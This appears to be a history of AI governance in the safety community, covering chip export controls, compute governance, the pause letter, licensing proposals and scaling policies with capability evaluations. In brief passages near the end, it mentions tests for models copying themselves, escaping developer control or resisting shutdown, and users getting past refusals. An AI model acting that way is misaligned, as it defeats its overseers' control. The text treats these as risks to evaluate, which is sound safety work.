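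The disagreement made it hard to spend money. Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in AI governance. Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were mainly longtermists, who give priority to the very long-run future, and few of them had the skills for this work. He mostly funded other people, but to do so with confidence he needed to know which goals to ask them to pursue. Commissioning research to identify those goals was also difficult, because non-longtermists tended to approach the questions differently.

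Muehlhauser saw some progress, though he thought the research had added only a little clarity. The work he had found most informative included forecasts by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy of when advanced AI would arrive, and CSET's studies of the supply chain for advanced chips. Most of the works he listed answered fairly specific questions about costs, trends or suppliers, with the exception of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which imagines a society of copied human minds. This pattern supports the people who had told Flynn that well-defined questions deserved more attention.

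Much as Flynn had four years earlier, he advised people to build skills and credibility for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which governments and companies might make the decisions that matter most. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected officials in the United States, China and a few other places to make the important decisions, along with technology companies that have very large amounts of compute and perhaps a few chip firms. The advice to earn trust over many years of service works better the later the crunch comes, and someone who started in 2021 would have only four years if it began in 2025.

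### A survey just before ChatGPT

In late 2022, Rethink Priorities tried to survey the field's views systematically. Respondents rated a list of intermediate goals and could propose others. They also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, predicted when transformative AI would arrive and described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could get a good long-term outcome.

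Rethink Priorities announced the survey in March 2023, but the public post contains no figures on how much respondents agreed. Although the survey was meant to give the field more clarity, readers at first had to request access to a folder and accept rules about sharing its contents. In July, Rethink Priorities opened the folder to anyone with the link, explaining under the post that this was partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed. The sharing rules stayed in place.

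One of the survey's designers regretted its timing. ChatGPT and other events had created opportunities for policy since the survey closed, and a reader in 2023 might find odd gaps in its list of goals.

Schuett and colleagues did find agreement in their 2023 expert survey, but they asked about company practices. People who disagree about whether AI progress should slow down can still agree that a company should test a model before releasing it.

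*Advanced AI Governance*, written after the survey, describes a field that still lacks clarity about its own research programs. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare rival plans for getting through the arrival of powerful AI, and observe that the policy goals worth pursuing depend greatly on which plan one believes in. A few of the people in the field who were informally interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought the field spent too much time on theories of how its work would help.

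### Why the waiting ended

Flynn had written that the waiting should end once research had made the questions manageable and a strategic direction had emerged. Policy work would then expand rapidly. It did so in 2023, but without an agreed direction. Changed circumstances explain most of this, since politicians suddenly wanted proposals and the community had to offer some.

Views had begun to shift before then. In November 2021, Todd (2021), in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, recommended strategy research and policy implementation as a single career path. Two months later, Clarke argued that people should start learning how to make policy before crunch time, and favored measures that would be useful in many scenarios, such as government monitoring of AI development. Years of strategy research had produced little agreement by then, so learning from experience probably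 contributed to the shift.

Some policy work went ahead anyway. Open Philanthropy made its grant to found CSET less than two years after Flynn declared most policy work on hold, and CSET was advising officials on chips long before anyone had settled the larger strategy.

Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". He gave no explanation, so he may have changed his mind because the research disappointed him, because the policy window opened, or for some other reason.

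## Computing power and chip export controls, 2018–2022

In February 2020, Carrick Flynn advised the US government to restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips and to leave most other AI exports alone. He made the case in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote after moving from Oxford to CSET, a Washington think tank. Less than three years earlier, he had called much AI policy work "necessarily on hold".

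The advice drew on research into how much compute AI developers use and which companies make the chips they use. Through that research, the safety community first identified a point where governments could act on AI with tools they already had.

### Measuring compute

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute used in the largest training runs since 2012. For some systems they counted operations from the published design. For others they multiplied the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, usually a third. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the neural network boom in 2012, trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, and both methods put its total at roughly 5 × 10^17 operations.

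"AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of chip improvement, would have produced a 7-fold increase. Later estimates from a much larger set of systems put the doubling time nearer six months, which is still about a fourfold increase each year.

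Amodei and Hernandez also observed that compute is much easier to measure than data or new algorithms, but they didn't propose controlling it. In a 2019 addendum, other OpenAI staff suggested only that governments consider more funding for academic research, because some kinds of AI research were becoming expensive. Hwang had already gone further in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that governments could monitor hardware more easily than software or data because fewer companies make it, and he named export controls as one available tool. He expected ethics principles to become harder to enforce as more people used AI, and thought hardware policy could supplement them.

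Hwang warned that this advantage might not last. Researchers were looking for ways to train models on fewer examples, which could reduce the need for compute, and worries about access to chips could push them to work harder on such methods.

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published "scaling laws" for language models. They found that a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better, fell smoothly as training compute increased, following L ∝ C^(−α), where L is loss, C is compute and α is a constant. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, whatever the starting amount. Researchers at DeepMind revised the details in 2022 but still found large returns to scale.

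Developers could now estimate the gains from a bigger training run before paying for it, which gave companies a reason to buy more chips and governments a reason to treat compute as a rough guide to what a model can do. The guide is only rough because scaling laws predict loss, and a model may suddenly acquire a particular skill, such as arithmetic.

### How an AI chip gets made

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip using specialized software, which a handful of firms sell. A factory, called a fab, builds the chip on a disc of silicon. Deposition machines add thin layers of material, lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern, and etching machines cut the pattern into the layer. The fab repeats these steps many times while other equipment checks for defects. Another company tests and packages the chips, which then go to data centers, where operators connect thousands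 of them to train a single model.

Several of these steps depend on very few firms. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing of chips at 10 nanometers and below, and Samsung did the rest. (Nanometer figures are labels for generations of chipmaking, and smaller numbers are more advanced.) Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market for rented data-center computing outside China.

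Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, called lithography the main choke point in China's supply chain. Chips at 5 nanometers require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and each costs more than $100 million. For chips between 45 and 7 nanometers, chipmakers can use an older method, for which ASML and Nikon of Japan were the only suppliers. American and Japanese firms led in most other chipmaking equipment.

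Khan, a researcher at CSET, estimated that without foreign equipment China's fabs would eventually be limited to 90 nanometers at best, while leading AI chips were usually made at 16 nanometers or smaller. Older chips can still do the same calculations, but CSET's *AI Chips*, which Khan wrote with Alexander Mann in 2020, estimated that using them costs tens to thousands of times more.

Khan thought China couldn't easily copy the machines because engineers learn to build them mainly through years of practice. He expected China to depend on foreign equipment for at least another decade. He called the analysis preliminary, though, and said it was unclear how long China would need if it made a concerted effort to acquire the know-how.

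### CSET's advice to Washington

In 2018 Congress told the Department of Commerce to consider export controls on emerging technologies, and Commerce asked the public for comments on AI. Matheny (2019) replied for CSET, which he had just founded, and sorted the options into three groups:

- **Software.** Controls would probably fail, because people can copy software easily and lawyers would struggle to define "AI". They would also discourage foreign researchers from working in the United States. Matheny made an exception for narrow products such as surveillance tools.
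- **Chips.** Controls were not desirable at that time, because they would push other countries to make their own.
- **Chipmaking equipment.** Controls would probably work. The machines are large, fragile and hard to build, and a few firms in democratic countries make them.

His evidence against controlling chips was a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used processors of its own design. The machine was the world's fastest for two years, and money that would have gone to Intel went to Chinese chipmakers. This was the best precedent available, but one case can't show how China would respond to losing the best AI chips, which are harder to replace.

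Flynn's 2020 brief repeated this advice and paid more attention to the order of the steps. He noted that Chinese firms might use imported equipment to make the replacement processors. Restricting the equipment first would remove that option, and chip controls could then work. Another Flynn brief, listed in his CSET biography, supported controls by several countries on both equipment and advanced chips.

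Khan wrote that the controls would reduce the equipment makers' sales. Applied Materials, an American company, got 30 percent of its 2019 revenue from China. Khan also wrote that some equipment makers might move their operations to countries without controls, as satellite companies had done, and that China might retaliate.

These papers don't discuss human extinction or the loss of control over AI. Matheny and Flynn wrote about democracies keeping their lead, and Flynn also wanted to limit China's use of AI for repression. They may have chosen arguments that officials would accept, but few CSET staff worked there because of AI's very long-term effects, so many of them probably held these views themselves.

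### The general theory of compute governance

Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest account of why compute makes a good lever, and they published it only in February 2024, more than a year after the main US controls. The 19 authors included staff from OpenAI and GovAI, among them Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe. They compared compute with the other things that go into training a model, using four properties:

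| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can outsiders find it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludability: can its owner keep others from using it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability: can people measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentration: do few suppliers provide it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements. They reasoned that AI data centers are huge and use as much power as a town, and that a chip one person is using isn't available to anyone else. By contrast, anyone who downloads a published algorithm can copy it indefinitely. Because a trained model is also easy to copy and needs few chips to run, Sastry and colleagues thought governments should watch the development of advanced models as well as their use.

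They proposed using compute for three purposes, which they called visibility, allocation and enforcement.

**Visibility** means knowing who can build advanced AI. An international registry of AI chips is one way to get it. Manufacturers would give every chip an identity that is hard to forge, and sellers would report each transfer. Auditors could then find missing chips and see who had enough for a large training run. The registry wouldn't show what the chips were being used for or who was using them, since many data centers rent their chips to other companies.

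**Allocation** means influencing who gets computing power and for what. A government could offer it cheaply to teams building defenses, such as software that finds and repairs security holes. As algorithms and chips improve, attackers will be able to do more with ordinary hardware that nobody can realistically control. Defenders with earlier access to the most powerful machines could prepare for those attacks.

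**Enforcement** means stopping people who break the rules. Manufacturers could make very large training runs difficult by building chips that connect quickly to only a limited number of others, since such runs require thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed. Owners could still use the chips for many smaller tasks. The limit would work without on-site inspectors, but it would also hinder harmless projects of the same size.

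Researchers studying these mechanisms disagreed about which were desirable, and most of the mechanisms had never been tried. Monitoring could expose private or commercially valuable information and give too much power to whoever ran it. A specialized model, such as one trained on biological data, might also be dangerous without using much compute.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

The first major use of this approach was against China. On 7 October 2022 the Department of Commerce issued a rule requiring companies to get a license, which it would usually refuse, before sending the most powerful AI chips there. The rule covered chips made abroad with American technology, so it also applied to TSMC.

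The rule covered chips that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800. Commerce calculated a chip's score by multiplying the number of operations it could perform, in trillions per second, by the number of bits used in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The second threshold was for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and was set at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed. Ordinary gaming chips fell outside the rule because they lacked such fast connections.

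The rule also restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for Chinese fabs that made advanced chips, and it barred Americans from helping those fabs without a license. Commerce said it wanted to stop China from using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. It didn't mention accidents with advanced AI, and the rule placed no duty on American developers.

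The controls also did not stop Chinese companies from renting the restricted chips from cloud providers inside or outside China, as the Congressional Research Service described in *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. Nvidia soon designed a version of the A100 for China with slower connections, one of several reasons Commerce revised the rule a year later.

### How much the safety community influenced the rule

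People from the community gave the government relevant advice through Matheny's letter, the CSET briefs and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, of which Matheny was a member. The lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady reported in *Federal AI Panel May Guide New Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that the commission had recommended controls to protect the hardware advantages of the United States and its allies. GovAI researchers also published *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) on a national security website, and *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the US government's tools for shaping AI. Khan co-wrote the review, and its acknowledgments thank Matheny, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker.

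Some of these people then joined the government. Matheny worked on technology policy at the White House from 2021 until mid-2022, when he left to run the research institute RAND. Khan joined the staff of the National Security Council, and Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, led its technology directorate.

The deliberations on the rule are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what any of them contributed, who chose the limits, or whether a CSET paper changed an official's mind. Other evidence suggests the government would have acted anyway. Reuters reported in January 2020 that US officials had started pressing the Netherlands in 2018, before CSET existed, to stop ASML from sending an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In 2020 Commerce cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips made with American technology and put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on a restricted list.

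Officials did not always start with hardware. The first AI export control that Bown (2020), a trade economist, describes was a January 2020 rule on software for analyzing satellite images. Matheny had made an exception for such narrow products, so the rule didn't contradict his advice, but it wasn't his first priority.

The October rule also departed from what CSET had said in 2019 and 2020 by restricting chips and equipment at the same time. Flynn's condition was that equipment controls come first, and in October 2022 the Netherlands and Japan had not yet agreed to join. The US government restricted the kinds of equipment that American firms dominated, an option Khan had mentioned in case the Dutch refused. CSET's research plausibly helped officials design the controls, but the evidence that it caused them is weak.

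### Slowing a rival, provoking a race or saving the lever for later

People in the safety community could support or oppose chip controls for different reasons. Matheny supported them because he thought the world would be less safe if democracies lost their lead in AI. A related argument is that a developer can stop to fix safety problems without losing its lead only if it is well ahead of its rivals. That argument assumes the leader would use its lead for safety, which the October rule did not require.

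Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that even talking about an AI race could encourage governments and companies to cut corners on safety. Flynn himself had written in 2017 that arms races are easier to start than to stop. His 2020 proposal tried to limit the danger by letting China keep buying most chips. China would then stay dependent on democratic suppliers, who could influence how it used AI. The defense analyst Paul Scharre, among others, later criticized the government for imposing the controls too early and giving up this dependence. Matheny had made a similar argument against chip controls in 2019. Defenders of the rule replied that China had been trying to make its own chips long before 2022.

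Another hope was that control of chips would one day support an international agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed building on the existing export controls to create a system like the one for nuclear materials. Countries could import the best chips if international inspectors certified that they regulated advanced AI properly. Belfield pointed out that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

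This plan conflicts with using the same chips to hold China back. An offer of chips is valuable only to a country that can't make good ones itself, and a ban gives China a strong reason to learn how. A ban also makes the offer less believable, because China would have to trust that a government trying to slow it down would supply it once it accepted inspections. Whether the United States could do both depends largely on how long the chip industry stays concentrated. If Khan was right that China would need foreign equipment for at least a decade, the United States had time to impose a ban first and negotiate afterwards. If not, it was using up leverage that it could have saved for a treaty.

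Veterans of the field still disagreed about whether slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe, so support for export controls had to depend on views about China or guesses about later agreements.

### What research explains and what rivalry explains

Research explains much of the community's interest in compute. Measured trends in training compute, a formula relating compute to performance, and a map of which firms made which machines all came before that interest and were the kind of evidence that could change minds. Muehlhauser's praise for CSET's supply-chain studies fits this explanation, but Open Philanthropy, where he was a grantmaker, had funded CSET and so had helped to create some of the evidence that influenced it. His approval is therefore weaker support for the findings than an outsider's would be. The findings could still be right, and the concentration of the lithography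 industry is easy to check.

US policy toward China had more to do with how quickly compute became subject to law. Three weeks before the October rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States wanted as large a lead as possible. Officials who shared this view needed a way to hurt China's chip industry, and the government already had laws and an agency for export controls.

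Compute measures that would have constrained American companies moved more slowly than export controls. In 2020, Brundage and his co-authors proposed precisely measuring the compute that AI projects use, which required no new discoveries about chips. But the US government had no comparable reason to hurry, and US developers had no federal duty to report their largest training runs until an executive order in October 2023.

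## Open letters and licensing proposals, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had more than 100 million users, according to Murray (2023). Until then, people worried about catastrophic risk from AI had mostly made their case to officials, researchers and companies. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's forum post *FLI open letter* (2023) guessed that public advocacy had not been a priority because nobody was sure what to ask for and people could talk to policymakers directly. By the summer of 2023, members of the community had publicly asked governments to halt the largest training runs or require a license for them.

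### Grace's case for slowing down

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, criticized people who feared extinction from AI for dismissing the idea of slowing it down almost without discussion. Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, a research group known for surveying AI researchers, thought it inconsistent that her colleagues had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI, yet considered it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one.

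She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. Almost nobody tries to clone humans, though no global treaty forbids it. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. But few of her examples offered governments the kind of power that AI might. Nuclear weapons did, and they have spread to nine countries despite decades of effort to contain them.

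The usual objection was that if careful American companies slowed down, careless or foreign ones would take the lead. Grace responded with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build weapons, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes all ten units that the other owns, so building is the better choice whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is also a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything. Your average results are then:

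| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You do not build | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the rival does. If both refrain, neither gains by starting.

With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and never better if it is above 90 percent. Grace reported that the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, which seems to leave the world in an arms race. But her example treats extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If it is ten times worse, the lower threshold drops from 45 percent to about 8 percent. The decision depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with extinction. Grace said the numbers were made up, and she claimed only that it is far from obvious that racing makes sense.

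She had answers to other objections too:

- **Delay would be short.** Even one extra year gives safety researchers more time, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020.
- **AI researchers would become enemies.** Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected campaigns for regulation to fail and to turn the field against people like him. Grace replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many already took the risk seriously.
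- **Regulators would not understand AI.** Grace thought ignorant rules usually slow things down anyway. This is her weakest answer, because a clumsy rule may slow careful developers more than careless ones.
- **Faster progress now may be safer.** Progress might be smoother, and safety research might work better on more advanced systems. Grace conceded that these arguments could go either way.

She tentatively concluded in favor of slowing down AI. She had been arguing about the subject for many months and thought people were coming round to her view, so some of the rethinking happened before ChatGPT. In her acknowledgments, she thanks Jaan Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, two founders of the Future of Life Institute, which soon publicly called for a slowdown.

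### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include all key developers and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules to ensure that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm caused by AI.

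OpenAI had written that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter replied that this point had come. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the proposed pause would not affect products already on the market or most AI research.

The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The organizers did not verify names at first, and the list briefly included Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had not signed. Few staff at the leading developers signed. *Request to AGI organizations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted seven research staff from DeepMind, nobody from Anthropic, and probably nobody from OpenAI.

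Not everyone who signed expected a pause, or even wanted one. One signatory wrote in a comment under that post that the aim was to get the government and the public thinking about regulation, and that a pause was probably unwise at that point. For a course paper, *Why They’re Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed a sample of early expert signatories. According to *Wired*’s account of their work, many did not expect AI to destroy humanity and were more worried about the pace of competition between companies.

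### Why some safety researchers would not sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, thought a six-month pause was far too short. He argued in *TIME* that developers should stop scaling up AI entirely until someone had solved the problem of aligning it with human values, according to Aaronson's summary in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be*.

Others supported a pause but objected to the letter. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant said that nobody could write rules within six months that would prove an AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The participant argued that if companies then announced rules anyway, a signatory who called them inadequate would look dishonest for having asked for them. The participant also distrusted governments to manage a moratorium, citing their handling of Covid.

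Another participant thought a six-month pause would use up part of OpenAI's lead too early and might leave several companies closely matched. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, doubted that six months would set OpenAI back much, since it could keep improving its methods and collecting data. He valued the pause mainly as practice in cooperation while at most four organizations could train anything stronger than GPT-4. That argument seems stronger than the case for the pause itself, which even its supporters said would do little directly for safety.

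Leopold Aschenbrenner, an economist who later joined OpenAI's safety staff, worried that a premature alarm would make people ignore later ones. *Is it time for a pause?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, favored asking companies to let outsiders test each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities. That was easier to enforce than a pause, and companies could agree to it without deciding whether AI was already too dangerous.

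The letter also combined warnings about extinction with warnings about propaganda and job losses. Mowshowitz regretted this, although he thought it was a deliberate way to build a coalition. The letter did not win over many AI ethics researchers. The linguist Emily Bender, whose work it cited, attacked the institute for its concern with the very long-term future.

### Six months later

No company paused. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk had registered a new AI company, X.AI, two weeks before the letter's date. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. When the six months ended, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

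The letter was more successful at getting attention. Congress held several hearings on AI, and the White House called in company leaders. But the letter came four months after ChatGPT, when politicians were already interested, so its effect is hard to isolate.

Safety researchers continued to disagree about pausing AI development. In September, Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a worldwide pause was unlikely to succeed and that the powers needed to enforce one could lead to permanent global tyranny. A few weeks later, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He was less sure about a partial pause, the only kind that seemed remotely achievable to him.

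### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 initial signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, though none of the three had signed the pause letter.

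The statement avoided the letter's problems by leaving out jobs, propaganda, deadlines and policy proposals. A company head could sign it without changing any plans. The signatures are therefore good evidence that concern about extinction had become respectable, but very weak evidence that the signatories agreed on what to do. Officials could now cite the developers on the risk, and in June the British government announced that it would host the first international AI safety summit.

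### Licenses for the most powerful models

Licensing makes an activity illegal without government permission, which the government can later withdraw. Governments already regulate drugs and passenger aircraft this way. In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser had found the field divided over its goals. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), written in a personal capacity, he suggested licenses for assembling large clusters of advanced chips and for developing frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest current capability.

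Much of the rest of Muehlhauser's list depended on these two. A regulator that doesn't know who is training a frontier model can't require the developer to protect it from theft or let an independent auditor test it. Someone with an undeclared cluster could also evade the rules altogether. He wanted developers to report accidents and near misses, as airlines do, and wanted large clusters to have a power switch that staff could use in an emergency. He thought being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period mattered more than slowing it immediately.

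Muehlhauser warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do harm. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without shares or pay. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) and saw the proposal for security features in chips as a step toward a surveillance society for computers. Muehlhauser had limited that proposal to the most advanced chips, but had also suggested that the features might monitor what those chips were doing.

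At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. The standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and escaping its developer's control, and independent auditors would check the results. He said that small companies and open-source projects should not face the same burden. IBM's representative opposed a new agency and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

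The most detailed version came in July in "Frontier AI Regulation", by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules would not be enough: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release; developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a released model; and models spread easily after a theft or an open release.

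They proposed three building blocks:

| Building block | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers, governments and outside experts agree on requirements and update them as knowledge improves. Early ones would cover risk assessment before release, outside testing, release decisions based on the results, and monitoring afterwards. |
| Registration and reporting | Developers tell regulators about their most advanced models, including how they trained and tested them. The law protects employees who report problems. |
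| Compliance | Companies may start by policing themselves. A regulator can later fine them or require a license before they release a model, and possibly before they train one. |

Requiring a license to release a model leaves a company free to experiment, but does not address theft of the model before release. Requiring a license to train one covers theft and accidents before release, but it delays research that may turn out to be harmless and makes regulators judge a model that does not exist yet. Anderljung and his co-authors presented licensing of development as a possibility, a more cautious position than Altman had taken before the Senate.

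### Regulatory capture and open models

Critics said that licensing would mostly help the companies that asked for it. A large company can pay for the lawyers and tests that a license requires. Its staff also often know more than the regulator's, so they end up shaping the rules, and the industry can gain control over the agency that regulates it, which is known as regulatory capture. Altman's critics became more suspicious in June, when *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act while he was calling for regulation around the world.

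Supporters replied that training a frontier model already cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so a rule limited to such models would exclude few newcomers. They could also argue that the alternative was to let the same companies set their own standards, which Hadfield and Clark criticize for leaving value judgments about AI to private actors whom voters cannot remove. Neither reply solves the problem of expertise, since in 2023 nearly everyone who knew how to test a frontier model worked for a developer or depended on one for access.

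The dispute over open models was harder to settle. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can't monitor the model's users or withdraw it. A license that required developers to keep this control would in effect ban the open release of any model it covered. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, argued in July 2023 that this would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and that outsiders need access to models to build defenses. Supporters of licensing answered that releasing a dangerous model's weights can't be undone, and that smaller models wouldn't need a license. The value of the restriction depended on whether the next generation of models would be dangerous, which nobody had shown.

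### Evidence or audience

Some people did change their views in these months because of what they learned about AI. Hinton left Google in May, saying he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4's abilities had made Yudkowsky less confident that language models were a dead end. Muehlhauser had favored government funding for American AI research a year earlier, but new analyses had made him think it would probably do harm by bringing advanced AI sooner.

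These changes mostly concerned how soon powerful AI might arrive. There was much less new evidence that it would be dangerous. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let an outside group, the forerunner of METR, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. The group found it ineffective at both. The survey figures that Grace cited also predated ChatGPT.

The audience for these proposals changed far more than the proposals did. The community had them before it found people who wanted them in 2023. Mittelstadt proposed licenses for developers of high-risk systems in 2019, when few politicians were listening. Muehlhauser said he published his list because many people had been asking him for policy ideas, and that none of the ideas were his own.

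Political interest then moved away from licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a plan for AI legislation in September 2023, and the Future of Life Institute campaigned for it with the youth group Encode Justice in October. Congress did not pass a licensing law, and the executive order issued that October adopted only the second building block, reporting duties.

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues, who relied heavily on "Frontier AI Regulation", still wrote that the question was how, and no longer whether, governments would regulate frontier AI. By April 2026, Winter and Bullock were recommending in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid overregulation in the short term and build up their own capacity first. Support for licensing thus rose and fell with the chance of passing it, as the changed-circumstances explanation predicts, although the public call for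 a slowdown returned in 2026.

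## Evaluations and scaling policies, 2023–2024

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate that AI models undergo tests tied to a license. Companies could also run such tests themselves without a license and announce beforehand what they would do if a model proved too capable. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. A scaling policy, also known as a frontier safety framework, is a developer's published set of rules tying further training or release to the results. These rules are if-then commitments, meaning that if a model can do X, the company will do Y before going further.

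### From a test to a halt

A company first names a model ability that worries it. It then sets a capability threshold, the level at which its existing safeguards would no longer be adequate, and a lower warning line that leaves a safety margin. It tests its models at intervals during training. If a model crosses the warning line, the company must have stronger safeguards ready or stop.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. Testers therefore do not have to guess who will get hold of the model. The paper also recommended alignment evaluations, which check whether a model is inclined to use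 its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown. The first scaling policies relied mainly on capability tests.

In a hypothetical test with invented numbers, a company measures how much its model would help people with little biology training to carry out a biological attack. It recruits 100 people who have taken only one university biology course and gives them written questions about the stages of an attack, from obtaining a known pathogen to releasing it. Half may use only the internet. The other half may also use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous questions, because a thief or a skilled user could get around the refusals. Specialists mark the answers out of 10, and the difference between the two groups' average scores is the model's "uplift".

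Suppose the internet group averages 3, and the company judges that novices who score 7 could plausibly carry out an attack. It sets the threshold at 7 and the warning line at 5. A model whose users average 4 gives some help, but training can continue until the next test. A later model brings its users to 5.5, which crosses the warning line. The company now needs filters that block questions about weapons and that experts have tried and failed to get past, as well as security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model. It can't release the model until the filters are in place. If the security is inadequate, it has to stop training as well, since thieves could take a more dangerous version before any release.

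OpenAI published a similar experiment in January 2024, with fifty biology experts and fifty students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to make a weapon and that the experiment did not cover physical construction. Shevlane and colleagues observed that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause harm on this scale. A written test can therefore overstate the danger, though it can also understate it if the testers use the model badly.

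In its first scaling policy, Anthropic promised to test a model whenever its effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as extra computing power, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed for a sixfold margin between the warning line and the real threshold. If a model fell just short of the warning line in one test and then grew fourfold before the next, it should still be below the real threshold when the next test detected that it had crossed the line.

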